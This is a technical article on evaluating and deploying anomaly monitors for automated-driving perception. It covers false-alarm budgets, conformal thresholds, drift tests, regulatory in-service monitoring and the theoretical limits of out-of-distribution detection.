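Most perception errors, such as a ghost object behind the car or a missed parked car on a side street, are harmless because they rarely change how the car should drive. *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues, 2022) therefore proposes scoring a monitor by its effect on the whole system. *Safety gain* is the danger the monitor removes, *residual hazard* is the danger that remains, and *availability cost* is the useful performance lost to its interventions. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) applies these measures to a driving monitor. For a monitor that only records tracks, the availability cost would be the time people spend looking at false alarms.

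Kaul and colleagues offer a way to put numbers on the danger. For a ghost ahead of the car, they calculate the braking it would provoke:

a = (v_car − v_ghost)² / ( 2 × (R − (v_car − v_ghost) × t) )

R is the distance to the ghost and t is the reaction time, which they set to 0.3 s. A car driving at 10 m/s towards a stationary ghost 20 m ahead would brake at 100 / (2 × 17) = 2.9 m/s². Multiplying the average braking by the ghost's duration gives the speed lost unnecessarily. If the ghost lasts for a single sample of 0.5 s, the car loses about 1.5 m/s. They class this as moderate, and a loss of 2.5 m/s or more as critical. For missed objects, they use the hardest braking needed to avoid a collision.

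By these measures, between 65% and 93% of the errors Kaul and colleagues examined were below the critical level. The share rated critical is probably still too high, because the calculation ignores lanes. Around 90% of the missed cars rated critical in nuScenes were not in the recording car's path, and many were over 20 m to the side. Kaul and colleagues recommend using the measures to choose which errors to look at first, not to prove safety. A test could use them to report how many critical errors a monitor catches, as well as how many errors it catches overall.

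Scoring only perception errors would leave out some of the cases a monitor is meant to catch. Two cars hit the pickup truck in Phoenix that was being towed facing backwards, though its track may have been perfectly accurate. If so, an alarm would have counted as false. To credit such alarms, the test has to include the planner. An engineer can run the planner on the recorded object list and check whether its planned path leads to a collision, much as Hanselmann and colleagues do with perception errors.

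## Setting the alarm threshold and acting on alarms

Test results give a false-positive rate per track, but the workload of reviewing alarms depends on how many arrive per hour, so a team has to convert one to the other before choosing a threshold. Fertig and colleagues note that processing false alarms is expensive, so a fleet can handle only a limited number, its *false-alarm budget*. They conclude that their monitor still works within a strict budget because it catches 23.4% of the injected faults at a false-positive rate of 1%, but whether 1% is strict depends on how many tracks a car records per hour.

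### From error rates to workload

If the 3,841 test tracks came from 150 scenes of 20 s, the size of the standard nuScenes validation set, the test covered 50 minutes of driving. This assumption is plausible because it gives about 26 tracks per scene, the same as the 18,253 training tracks give over the 700 standard training scenes. An hour of driving at that density would contain about 4,600 tracks, so a false-positive rate of 1% would mean about 46 false alarms an hour, or one every 78 s.

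The share of alarms that are real also depends on how common anomalies are:

real share = π × TPR / ( π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR )

Here π is the share of tracks that are anomalous, and TPR and FPR are the true-positive and false-positive rates. If one track in 1,000 is anomalous, an hour contains 4.6 anomalous tracks. The table uses the TPR and FPR for angle-based scoring.

| False-positive rate | False alarms per hour | Anomalies caught per hour | Real share of alarms |
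|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 46 | 1.1 | 2.3% |
| 5% | 230 | 2.4 | 1.0% |
| 52.8% | 2,430 | 4.4 | 0.2% |

The true anomaly rate, π, is unknown, and the share of alarms that are real depends on it. In the first row, 19% of alarms would be real at one anomaly in 100 tracks, but only 0.2% at one in 10,000. The table also assumes that the monitor catches real anomalies as often as injected speed jumps, which is optimistic.

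An engineer with a single test car could tolerate 46 false alarms an hour. A fleet of 1,000 cars that each drive ten hours a day would produce 460,000 a day. At 30 s per alarm, reviewing a day's alarms would take about 3,800 hours, or 480 people working full time. A team that can review 1,000 alarms a day needs a rate of about one false alarm in 46,000 tracks. The published results only go down to one in 100, and 3,841 normal tracks are far too few to measure how many anomalies the monitor would still detect at that lower rate.

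Recording only each day's highest-scoring tracks is a simple way to stay within the budget. It fixes the workload in advance, but the team gets as many alarms on a day when nothing went wrong as on a day when a software update broke the tracker.

#### One verdict per track or many

These figures also assume that the monitor checks each track once, after it has ended. A monitor that runs while the car drives would more naturally check a track again at every new sample. A track that lasts a whole nuScenes scene has 40 samples, so it would get 33 checks from the eighth sample onwards. If each check had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 1 − 0.99³³ = 28%. Successive checks use mostly the same samples, so the real figure will be lower, but still above 1%.

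Engineers correct this by replaying each recorded track sample by sample, noting the highest score it reaches, and choosing the threshold from those scores. The false-alarm rate then applies to whole tracks again, but the threshold is higher and the monitor detects fewer anomalies.

### A threshold from unlabelled tracks

Choosing a threshold doesn't require any labelled anomalies. Engineers hold back some recorded tracks that they haven't used to train the encoder or to fit the scoring method, and compute their anomaly scores s₁ to sₙ. A new track with score s then gets a *conformal p-value*:

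p = (1 + number of held-out scores ≥ s) / (n + 1)

The monitor raises an alarm if p is at most α, the alarm rate the team has chosen. Suppose four of 999 held-out tracks score at least as high as the new one. Then p = 5/1,000 = 0.5%, which is an alarm at α = 1% but not at α = 0.1%.

The guarantee is that a new track raises an alarm with probability at most α. This assumes only that the new track and the held-out tracks are *exchangeable*, meaning that every order of them is equally likely. The new score is then equally likely to take any rank among the n + 1 scores, so it has at most a 1% chance of being in the top 1%. The scores don't need to follow a bell curve or any other particular distribution. The guarantee would hold even for a monitor that scored tracks at random, because it limits how often alarms occur but doesn't ensure that the monitor detects anomalies.

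Unlabelled held-out tracks will include a few anomalies, and these do less harm in setting the threshold than in training. If the new tracks contain the same mixture, α limits the total rate of alarms, real and false, which is what a team with a fixed number of reviewers needs. But a very low α can make the monitor miss anomalies even when it ranks them perfectly. Suppose 0.1% of the tracks are anomalous and all of them score higher than every normal track. The monitor catches them all at α = 1%, but at α = 0.05% the threshold falls among the anomalies' scores and the monitor misses half of them.

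The tracks used to set the threshold have to be held out from training. A model usually fits its training data a little better than new data, so training tracks tend to get lower anomaly scores, and a threshold based on them will tend to raise more false alarms than intended. For the Gaussian mixture, Fertig and colleagues use an adaptive threshold based on the embeddings of the training tracks.

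#### The lowest rate the data can support

With n held-out tracks, no new track can get a p-value below 1/(n + 1), so the monitor never raises an alarm if α is lower than that. With 18,253 held-out tracks, as many as Fertig and colleagues had for training, the lowest usable false-alarm rate is one in 18,254. At 4,600 tracks an hour, that is about one false alarm every four hours. With 3,841 held-out tracks, it is about one every 50 minutes.

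The 50 minutes is also the length of the recordings those tracks came from, because a team that wants to support one false alarm in a given number of hours needs at least that many hours of held-out driving. The fleet that can review 1,000 alarms a day needs at least ten hours, nearly twice the length of the entire nuScenes dataset, and a target of one false alarm in 1,000 hours requires at least 1,000 hours.

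Those are minimums, and a threshold set with the minimum is unreliable because it equals the highest held-out score. The guarantee holds on average over many sets of held-out tracks, but a team has only one set. At the minimum, there is a 5% chance that the true false-alarm rate is at least three times the intended one. With 100 held-out tracks above the threshold, the true rate is typically within about 10% of the intended one. Setting a threshold with that precision for one false alarm every four hours would take 400 hours of held-out driving. A fleet can collect that much in a morning, but it is out of reach for a research group using a public dataset.

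#### Why tracks are not exchangeable

Tracks from one scene resemble each other. They share the weather, the street and the recording car's own movements, and if rain makes one track jittery it probably affects the rest. Statisticians estimate the effect by dividing the number of tracks by

1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of tracks per scene and ρ is the correlation between two tracks from the same scene. With 26 tracks per scene and a correlation of 0.1, which is only a guess, the 3,841 tracks carry about as much information as 1,100 independent ones. False alarms will also come in bursts. A budget of 46 an hour may in practice mean 300 in a wet hour and ten in a dry one.

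Using one random track from each held-out scene makes the guarantee valid again for a track from a new scene, as long as the scenes are exchangeable. With 150 scenes, however, the lowest possible rate is one in 151. Dividing the data by scene also matters. If tracks from one scene end up in both the training set and the held-out set, the held-out tracks will resemble the training data more than tracks from new streets do, and the threshold will be too low.

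New driving conditions are a bigger problem. The nuScenes scenes are slow, hand-picked city driving, so they are not exchangeable with driving on a German motorway or routine driving in Boston. A threshold set on those scenes could produce far more false alarms than intended on the motorway and fewer in routine Boston driving.

Software updates can change the scores even when nothing on the road has changed. A new tracker version that smooths positions less will make every track more jittery, and a retrained encoder produces different embeddings. The old scores then can't be compared with new ones, so the team has to compute new held-out scores. If it has kept the raw sensor recordings, it can run the new software on them instead of driving for as many hours again.

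### Noticing drift

*Drift* is a change in the data after engineers have set the threshold. They can detect it from the p-values. As long as new tracks are exchangeable with the held-out ones, about 10% of p-values should fall below 0.1, another 10% between 0.1 and 0.2, and so on. A rise in the lowest group means unusual tracks have become more common. Checking all the p-values reveals drift sooner than waiting for alarms, since an hour contains 4,600 p-values but only 46 alarms.

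A running test can use the same idea. The program starts with a stake of 1 and multiplies it after each track by

0.5 / √p

A p-value of 0.01 multiplies the stake by 5, one of 0.25 leaves it unchanged, and one of 0.81 cuts it to 0.56. Without drift, the average factor is 1, and the chance that the stake ever reaches 100 is at most 1%. If an update caused 10% of p-values to fall below 0.01 instead of 1%, with the rest still spread evenly, the stake would take roughly 300 tracks on average to reach 100. The 1% limit holds exactly only if each new track joins the comparison set after its own test and ties are broken at random. The program should also use only one track per scene, or a single rainy street could trigger the alarm.

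The test detects a change but not its cause, which might be a new city, a worse tracker or a real increase in anomalies. Comparing cars helps narrow down the cause. If the alarm rate rises in only one car, a sensor in that car may have moved. A rise in every car on the day of an update points to the software, and a rise in every car in one city points to the city. A falling alarm rate is also worth checking, because a tracker that smooths too strongly produces tracks that look very normal.

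When drift occurs, someone should look at a sample of the newly unusual tracks before changing the threshold. Choosing a new threshold from recent tracks restores the intended number of alarms whatever caused the drift. If an update has made 3% of all tracks wrong in the same way, the new threshold will accept many of them and the warning will disappear.

### What the car does after an alarm

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which sets the rules for approving fully automated vehicles, uses the term *control strategy* for a system's response to difficult conditions. Its examples include a lower maximum speed, remote intervention and a *minimal risk manoeuvre*, which stops the vehicle in a safe condition. A monitor can also just record, without changing how the vehicle drives. The estimates below are for 46 false alarms an hour and use an assumed duration for each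 response.

| Response | Effect of 46 false alarms an hour | Acceptable delay |
|---|---|---|
| Record 20 s of data | The car records for 15 minutes of every hour | As long as the data are still in memory |
| Slow down for 10 s | The car drives slowly 13% of the time | A few seconds |
| Ask a remote operator, 1 minute each | Each car occupies an operator for 46 minutes of every hour | Longer than a few seconds, if the car can wait safely |
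| Stop | The car stops every 78 s | Often less than a second in an emergency |

Recording data is the only practical response to an alarm at this rate. Even with one false alarm per four hours of driving, a fleet of 1,000 cars, each driving ten hours a day, would make about 2,500 unnecessary stops a day if the cars stopped at every alarm.

The costs can also be compared directly. Let q be the share of alarms that are real, B the benefit of responding to a real one and C the cost of responding to a false one. Responding is worthwhile on average if qB > (1 − q)C, which means

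B / C > (1 − q) / q

With q = 2.3%, the benefit has to be about 43 times the loss. Recording easily meets this requirement, because a false alarm takes half a minute of someone's time and a real one may reveal a fault that affects the whole fleet. Sudden braking probably doesn't meet it. Most perception errors don't endanger anyone, so braking helps with only a fraction of the real alarms, and braking on any false alarm risks a rear-end collision.

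If the monitor is somewhat more reliable, slowing down after an alarm is a good compromise. Braking distance grows with the square of the speed, so slowing from 50 to 40 km/h shortens it by 36% and delays the passengers by only a few seconds.

A fully automated car may have nobody to hand control to. Under the Commission's definitions, a remote intervention operator may ask for a minimal risk manoeuvre, or confirm a manoeuvre that the system proposes while the car stands still, but must not drive the car. An immediate fallback would have to be a second driving system on board, and it would make the same mistake if it used the same faulty object list.

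Stopping isn't always safe. Aslam, Buragohain and colleagues (2024), in *A Method for the Runtime Validation of AI-based Environment Perception*, note that a car at high speed on a highway may not be able to reach a safe state immediately. They argue that future systems must be *fail-operational*, meaning they can continue safely after a fault instead of only braking.

Their own monitor compares camera and lidar object lists and triggers such a reaction if the lists conflict. It reduces unnecessary reactions by checking only a region around the car, computed from the car's speed, steering angle and dimensions. The limits for an acceptable difference come from a hazard analysis and depend on how much harm an error could do, whereas a conformal threshold depends only on how often alarms occur. A team could use both. If one track in ten came close to the car's path, ignoring the others would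 reduce 46 false alarms an hour to about five without making the monitor less sensitive to tracks near the path. Aslam and colleagues tested their design with a model car in a laboratory and judged the results qualitatively, so its false-alarm rate on the road is unknown.

#### How late the alarm comes

The eight-sample minimum delays the first verdict on an object by 3.5 s, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 49 m. If a pedestrian steps out 30 m ahead, the car reaches them in 2.2 s, before the monitor's first verdict, although braking at 6 m/s² could have stopped it in about 16 m. The delay hardly matters for recording, provided the car continuously buffers roughly the last 20 s of sensor data and saves them when an alarm occurs.

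A higher sampling rate would help, because eight samples at ten per second span only 0.7 s. But the encoder would need new training data at that rate, and 0.7 s of motion contains less information about how an object behaves.

For an object that the car has already tracked for a while, the monitor could react to a fault at the next sample. It is unclear how well this would work, because Fertig and colleagues tested on complete tracks. In the running example, the encoder gets four samples before the wrong speed and three normal ones after it, and the later ones help to show that the jump was an error. When the fault occurs, the jump might still be real acceleration. Simple rules, such as comparing speed with position, need only two samples, and a comparison between two sensors can work with one. These checks are better candidates for a fast response, although they also raise false alarms.

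### Triage and retraining

Fertig and colleagues leave the analysis of flagged objects for later because their monitor only records them. They note that cars often send such detections to the manufacturer, which can use them to build datasets of difficult cases or retrain its models.

*Triage* is the sorting of alarms by what should happen next. The car has to upload some camera or lidar data with each flagged track, because the track alone often can't show what caused the anomaly. Grouping similar alarms saves a lot of work. If a badly tracked row of parked cars outside a stadium causes 200 alarms, their embeddings will probably lie close together, and a reviewer needs to look at only a few. Each group then belongs to one of these categories:

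| Finding | What the team does with it |
|---|---|
| Perception error | Correct the labels and add the scene to the perception system's training data |
| Real but unusual behaviour | Add it to the planner's tests, and check how the car reacted |
| Ordinary track | Add it to the monitor's own training data |
| Unclear | Keep it, and see whether similar cases turn up |

If 2.3% of alarms are real, reviewing 1,000 alarms finds about 23 real anomalies. That is a low yield, but a random sample of 1,000 from the nearly 100,000 tracks that produced those alarms would contain only about one real anomaly.

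The monitor and the perception system need separate training data. A scene with a perception error is valuable for retraining the detector once people have corrected the labels. The faulty track must stay out of the monitor's training data, or the monitor will learn to treat the error as normal. Real but unusual behaviour requires more judgement. For example, a vehicle being towed backwards should probably keep raising alarms until the planner has passed tests with such vehicles.

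Adding ordinary tracks to the training data reduces false alarms, but it can also make the monitor miss faults that resemble them. It therefore makes sense to repeat the fault-injection tests after each retraining, then compute a new threshold from fresh held-out tracks. Flagged tracks can't be used for this because the monitor selected them for being unusual.

Aslam and colleagues describe a similar cycle for their monitor. Engineers develop the monitor alongside the driving system, use it on the road to log deviations and new situations, and use the logs to improve the requirements and tests for the next version. One monitor in their design checks whether the situation resembles those considered during development, and another checks whether the perception output is consistent. Separate logs make triage easier, because an error in a familiar situation suggests a weakness in the software,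 while a new situation without an error suggests a gap in the tests.

### Rules on monitoring after approval

Manufacturers of automated vehicles increasingly have to collect safety evidence after a vehicle is on the road, whether or not they use a learned monitor. Regulators call this *in-service monitoring and reporting*.

According to Fertig and colleagues, ISO 21448, the SOTIF standard, prescribes monitoring during the operation phase to find unknown and potentially hazardous situations that earlier validation missed or did not cover well enough. The standard is not a law, but the monitoring it prescribes is close to what a label-free monitor does.

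#### European Union

EU Regulation 2022/1426, which is in force, defines in-service monitoring as data that the manufacturer collects, together with data from other sources, to get evidence of the automated driving system's safety in the field. To demonstrate that safety, the manufacturer passes data on to the authorities that approve vehicle types, which the regulation calls in-service reporting.

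The regulation also has a counterpart to SOTIF called *operational safety*, defined as the absence of unreasonable risk from functional insufficiencies, such as false and missed detections, and from disturbances, such as fog or low sun. An anomaly monitor could supply evidence on both kinds of risk, but the definitions leave the choice of method to the manufacturer.

The regulation still covers only vehicles that operate in a predefined area or on a predefined route, and automated valet parking, in which a car parks itself. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) states that manufacturers can use the scheme for at most 1,500 registrations per vehicle type per year. This amendment, in force since 24 March 2026, prepares for the removal of that limit for valet parking, where the speed may not exceed 30 km/h. A low speed makes stopping on an alarm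 more acceptable, because a car braking at 6 m/s² from 30 km/h stops in less than 6 m.

It also requires the manufacturer to make arrangements with suppliers and service providers so that their work meets the safety management requirements. These arrangements matter for monitoring because a carmaker that buys its perception software can't triage alarms properly unless the supplier explains what changed in each update.

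The limit on registrations restricts how much data a manufacturer can collect. A manufacturer that registered the full year's 1,500 cars and drove each for ten hours a day would record 15,000 hours a day, which is plenty for setting a threshold. But a pilot with ten cars driving the same hours would need ten days to collect 1,000 hours.

#### United Nations

A UN forum for vehicle rules adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026 (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). Manufacturers must continuously monitor and report how their vehicles perform after deployment, and each vehicle must store safety-relevant data for later oversight (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026).

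UN News expected the regulation to enter into force about a month later, but it was not in force by early December. In its official notification of 30 July 2026, the United Nations (2026) still calls it a draft, with the provisional number 185. It will count as adopted after six months unless more than a fifth of the countries in the underlying agreement object. The earliest adoption date is therefore the end of January 2027.

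This regulation relies more on safety management, the manufacturer's safety case and in-service monitoring than on pass/fail tests, according to Japan's representative in a session report included in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced* (2026). A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough. If the evidence gathered before approval is less standardised, evidence from the road has to compensate.

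The same forum produced a parallel set of rules, Global Technical Regulation No. 26, for countries such as the United States that take part through a different agreement. These rules don't bind manufacturers directly. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that each country is expected to start a process to adopt some or all of such a regulation into national law, and must give its reasons in writing if it can't.

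#### What manufacturers have to report

Regulators are mainly interested in events, whereas an anomaly monitor mostly flags harmless oddities. The draft global regulation asked for periodic reports and for reports of "significant" and "critical" occurrences. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), an American industry group, objected that a threshold based on medical attention could include someone who buys a bandage at a pharmacy, and that one based on towing could include cars immobilised by a minor electronic fault. It also argued that manufacturers would have to report the same incidents twice under American rules. The Alliance represents the companies that would do the reporting, but the thresholds it describes would create the same problem as false alarms, because a threshold that is too low makes the serious cases harder to find. A wrong speed estimate that harms nobody would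 meet neither the medical threshold nor the towing one.

Unusual tracks could still be useful as a *leading indicator*, a measure that changes before accidents happen. GlobalAutoRegs (2026) summarises research on such indicators that the European Commission presented in October 2026. On a collection of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes, the distance to the vehicle ahead distinguished crashes from normal driving with an AUROC of 0.883, and the time to collision did so with 0.832. Both measures describe danger directly. Using an alarm rate as an indicator would first require evidence that it predicts danger at all, and Lyu and colleagues found only a loose relation between unusual movement and danger on motorways.

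The details are still changing. GlobalAutoRegs also lists candidate amendments from the Commission on in-service monitoring, and a British paper on what vehicles should record and report after stopping in a minimal risk condition. Japan has proposed examining whether end-to-end systems need their own requirements, because it is hard to find the cause of an accident when a single network handles everything from sensor input to driving.

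### What operators disclose

Operators say more about the design of their monitoring than about its results, and neither Waymo's nor Tesla's description includes a false-alarm rate. Waymo mentions that its cars validate their output while driving. After a fatal crash in 2016, Tesla announced a "shadow mode", in which driving software runs in the background without controlling the car. Aslam and colleagues recount that in that crash neither the driver nor Autopilot recognised a white-sided lorry against a bright sky, although Autopilot had by then covered more than 200 million km.

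Companies disclose failures in more detail when a regulator requires it. In the recall after two of its cars hit the same towed pickup, Waymo explained which prediction had gone wrong, but not whether any monitor had flagged the pickup before the first collision. To judge a monitor, an outsider would need to know at least the hours driven, the number of alarms, the share that people reviewed and the share that turned out to be real.

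## Judging a monitor against failures nobody foresaw

Testing a monitor requires examples of failures, and a failure is no longer unforeseen once someone has made or collected examples of it. This applies to injected faults, such as the speed jumps of Fertig and colleagues, and also to a tracker's own mistakes, because engineers can only put them in a test after finding them.

The share of all anomalies that a monitor misses on the road is a sum over the different kinds of anomaly:

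miss rate = w₁m₁ + w₂m₂ + … + w_new × m_new

Here w₁ is the share of anomalies that belong to the first known kind, and m₁ is the share of those that the monitor misses. w_new is the share of anomalies that belong to kinds nobody has recorded yet. Injection tests measure m for the known kinds, and statistical methods can give some information about w_new, but no test measures m_new, the share of the unrecorded kinds that the monitor misses. Dropping the last term isn't safe either. Adee, in a thesis on the SOTIF of lidar-based vehicle detection, argues that developers of vehicles for an open environment can never completely disregard their ignorance of some conditions.

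Whether a failure counts as unforeseen also depends on whose knowledge we consider. Madala and Do, in *Resolving Confusion of Unknowns in Autonomous Vehicles*, point out that the safety standards cover unknowns from the viewpoint of analysts and engineers, and that other viewpoints give different unknowns. For example, a fault that is new to a monitor's designers may be familiar to the technician who cleans the lidars.

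### Every anomaly score has a blind spot

Most monitors reduce each track to a single anomaly score. *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* (Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath, 2021) proves that for any such score there are anomalies that it detects no better than chance. If the threshold flags 1% of normal tracks, it also flags 1% of these anomalies, and moving the threshold doesn't help. This holds even if the score is computed from the exact distribution of normal data.

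An example adapted from theirs shows why. Suppose a tracker's position error has independent forward and sideways parts that follow the same bell curve around zero. The monitor scores each error by its probability density, which depends only on the error's distance from zero. A fault then makes the two parts always have the same sign without changing their sizes, so an error of (0.6, −0.8) m becomes (0.6, 0.8) m. Both errors are 1 m from zero and get the same score. The faulty errors therefore have the same distribution of scores as the normal ones, and no threshold on the score can separate them.

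The proof assumes that the score discards some information about the track and that the monitor judges one track at a time. An engineer who saw fifty errors from the faulty tracker would notice that the signs always agree, whereas in normal data they disagree half the time. This is a good reason to look at batches of tracks as well as single ones.

An anomaly that one score misses may still be detectable with another. A score that multiplies the forward and sideways errors would flag this fault twice as often as normal data, because only half of the normal products are positive, but it would miss other anomalies. Zhang and colleagues conclude that comparing scores makes sense only after someone has specified which anomalies matter.

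When a faulty track could also have been a normal one, perfect detection is impossible, and a better model of normal data can make detection worse. Zhang and colleagues showed this with images by treating one trained image model as the exact source of normal data and briefly training a second model on its output. The second model separated photographs of celebrities from the normal images with an AUROC of 0.98, compared with 0.96 for the exact model. A monitor therefore needs to be tested on anomalies, however well it fits normal tracks.

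### Densities depend on the choice of coordinates

Density scoring relies on the idea that improbable tracks are anomalous. Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, object that the density at a point depends on the units and coordinates used to describe it. If a function f converts a quantity x into another quantity without losing information, then

density of f(x) = density of x / |f′(x)|

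where f′ is the slope of f. Where f stretches the scale, it spreads the data out and lowers the density.

Suppose the speeds v of normal cars lie between 0 and 20 m/s with a density of v/200, so higher speeds are more common. One engineer monitors the speed. Another monitors the braking distance at 6 m/s², which is v²/12, and a third monitors v³, which is proportional to the power needed to overcome air resistance. All three have the same information about each car and a perfect density model.

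| Monitored quantity | Density for a car at 2 m/s | Density for a car at 16 m/s | Which car looks more anomalous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed, v | 0.01 | 0.08 | The slow one |
| Braking distance, v²/12 | 0.03 | 0.03 | Neither |
| v³ | 0.00083 | 0.00010 | The fast one |

For the braking distance, the slope is v/6, so the density is (v/200) / (v/6) = 0.03 for every car. Le Lan and Dinh show that a conversion to a uniform density like this one exists under weak assumptions, in any number of dimensions, and that other conversions can give each point almost any score. They argue that an anomaly should remain an anomaly whichever coordinates describe it. Densities change with the coordinates, so a density-based method always assumes that some particular coordinates are the right ones.

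The encoder in Fertig and colleagues' monitor determines the coordinates of the embeddings. A retrained encoder may stretch the embedding space differently, and the Gaussian mixture could then rank the same tracks differently. Local Outlier Factor should be less sensitive to this, because a smooth change of coordinates stretches the areas around a point and its neighbours by about the same amount. With enough recordings, it would give both cars in the example a value near 1 in all three versions.

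Zhang and colleagues reply that the objection doesn't apply to values that never occur in normal data. In the example, a car at 30 m/s has a density of zero, which stays zero when divided by any slope. They believe the well-known failures of density models come instead from errors in the estimated density.

Even tiny errors of this kind can do harm. In one of their examples, a million kinds of normal input are equally likely, and 10,000 other kinds never occur. A model wrongly assigns 1% of the total probability to the impossible kinds. Each impossible kind then gets a probability of 0.01/10,000 = 0.000001, while each normal kind gets 0.00000099. The impossible inputs now look slightly more normal than the real ones, although the model's average log probability on normal data has fallen by only 0.01. An engineer who checks only how well the model fits normal recordings would hardly notice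 the error.

### When normal data are enough

Collecting more normal tracks improves the estimate of normal traffic, but it may not be enough to produce a reliable monitor. Fang, Li and colleagues studied when it is enough in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022). They call detection *learnable* if a single training method, given enough normal samples, gets arbitrarily close to the lowest achievable error rate for every combination of normal and anomalous data under consideration.

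If all combinations are allowed, detection is learnable only in trivial cases. The difficulty comes from values that both normal and anomalous tracks can have. Suppose the mismatch between a track's speed and its positions is evenly spread between 0 and 2 m/s for normal tracks and between 1 and 3 m/s for anomalous ones. A track with a mismatch between 1 and 2 m/s could then be either normal or anomalous.

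If a quarter of all tracks are faulty, accepting this middle range is best and gives an error rate of 12.5%. If three quarters are faulty, flagging the range is best and gives an error rate of 12.5%, while accepting it gives 37.5%. The normal recordings look the same in both cases, so the training method cannot use them to determine which rule is better.

A team with a limit on false alarms can avoid this particular dilemma by fixing the share of normal tracks the monitor flags, however common faulty tracks are. But Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, prove similar impossibility results for the area under the ROC curve, which doesn't depend on how common anomalies are. They advise against expecting any one algorithm to work everywhere.

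Detection can be impossible to learn even if normal and anomalous tracks never have the same values. Any finite set of recordings has gaps, and a new track in a gap may be an anomaly or normal traffic that nobody has recorded yet. The 2022 paper proved this impossibility for certain families of detectors. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) extended the result to all detectors, even when the amount of data needed may differ from case to case.

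They also found conditions under which detection works. The most useful one is that every anomaly is more than a known distance τ from all normal data. The monitor can then accept a new track if it is within τ of a recorded one and flag it otherwise. This rule never misses an anomaly, and its false alarms become rarer as the recordings cover more of the normal data. If the normal data also lie in a region of limited size, the team can calculate in advance how many recordings are enough. A sufficiently smooth density can replace the minimum-distance condition, as long as normal and anomalous data don't overlap.

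The number of recordings needed can still be enormous in the worst case. For one feature, such as a speed between 0 and 40 m/s with a τ of 1 m/s, a few dozen well-spread recordings cover the range. But dividing each of an embedding's 32 dimensions into only three intervals gives about 1.9 quadrillion cells, far more than the 18,253 training tracks Fertig and colleagues had. A monitor of this kind can work only if real embeddings occupy a very small part of this space.

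#### Real anomalies are not arbitrary

The impossibility proofs allow anomalies constructed to defeat a particular score, but real road users have mass and obey the laws of motion, and sensors fail in a limited number of ways. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors may work better in practice than in theory because real data have properties that make detection easier.

An engineer can also foresee the effect of a failure without foreseeing its cause. A check that compares the camera's object list with the lidar's can flag a deer or a fallen tree that only the lidar detects, even if the engineer never thought of either obstacle. Likewise, a check that compares speed with position covers any software bug that corrupts only one of them. These checks catch unforeseen failures only when the failures produce the expected disagreement, so the camera-lidar check can't catch a fault that makes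 both sensors miss an obstacle.

The distance condition is harder to defend for tracks. A track with a speed jump of 5 m/s is probably far from normal tracks, but a slow drift begins within the tracker's usual noise, and no value of τ separates drift from noise.

A monitor that keeps adapting to new data still needs an assumption of this kind. *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) compares a change in normal traffic with a rise in anomalies, where both produce identical unlabelled data. Without labels or further assumptions, a method can't tell which has happened. It may learn anomalies as normal if it accepts the new data, or flag ordinary traffic if it rejects the data. The paper's method controls the false-alarm rate but will miss some anomalies in the range where the two situations look alike.

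### What a perfect test result proves

Suppose a team injects 300 speed jumps and the monitor flags every one. If the monitor misses a fraction m of such jumps, the probability of it missing none of the 300 is (1 − m)³⁰⁰. For m = 1% this is 4.9%, so the team can say with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below about 1%. When there are no misses, this 95% limit is approximately 3 divided by the number of injected faults.

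This limit applies only to speed jumps like those in the test, not to swapped identities or ghosts. It also holds only if the 300 cases are independent and come from the same conditions as the driving. If all 300 came from dry days, but a fifth of driving takes place in rain and the monitor misses half of the jumps there, the overall miss rate would be at least 10%. Popov similarly objects that crash rates estimated from road tests can be too optimistic when the models ignore changing road conditions.

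To say something about new kinds of fault, one has to count kinds instead of individual faults. Thai and Nguyen (2026), in *How Many Categories Are Enough?*, work out the numbers for a related problem, false alarms in industrial inspection. They wanted to set an alarm threshold for a new category of product using images from other categories. More images of the same products don't show how much products differ from each other, so the number of categories limits what one can conclude. Even if no false alarm occurs in any of n categories, a 95% confidence limit that makes no assumptions about the distribution can't be lower than

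1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The same arithmetic applies to missed faults. If a monitor caught every example of six kinds of fault, the upper limit on its average miss rate for a seventh kind would be 39%, however many examples of each kind the team had injected. With no misses, lowering the limit to 20% would require testing at least 14 kinds, 10% would require 29, and 5% would require 59.

Thai and Nguyen had only three or four categories left for this step after using the others to set up the method. Their procedure produced no usable threshold in any of the 960 configurations they tried. When they analysed the same data by counting images, they got a usable threshold in 37% to 60% of cases, but those thresholds were guaranteed only for the mixture of products already in the data.

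Even 59 kinds of fault would be enough only if they were a random sample of the kinds that occur on the road, and nobody can draw such a sample when some kinds are unknown. Engineers tend to think of faults that are easy to describe, and these may well be easier to detect too.

### How often new kinds turn up

The share of anomalies that belong to a new kind, w_new, is easier to estimate. The usual method is the *Good-Turing estimator*, which goes back to the British codebreakers of the Second World War. Hsu (2025), in *Missing mass problem and Good-Turing estimator*, writes it as

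estimated share of unseen kinds = number of kinds seen exactly once / number of observations

Suppose reviewers have sorted 1,000 logged anomalies by kind, and 40 kinds appear only once. The estimated probability that the next anomaly is of a new kind is then 40/1,000 = 4%.

The formula comes from leaving out each of the 1,000 anomalies in turn and checking whether its kind appears among the other 999. Only the 40 singletons have no match, so 4% of the anomalies would have been of a new kind. Strictly, this estimates the probability of a new kind after 999 observations, not 1,000, but the difference is negligible here.

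The 4% is the combined share of all unseen kinds. *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (2022) stresses that estimates like this one don't give the probability of any single unseen kind. A kind that made up 0.3% of anomalies would have had a 95% chance of appearing at least once in 1,000 observations, so the unseen 4% most likely consists of many rare kinds.

A kind of failure that has occurred only once or twice can be almost as much of a problem as one that has never occurred, because engineers have too few examples to test on. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends the estimate to these rare cases by measuring how much of a system's operation falls in conditions with fewer than a chosen minimum number of examples.

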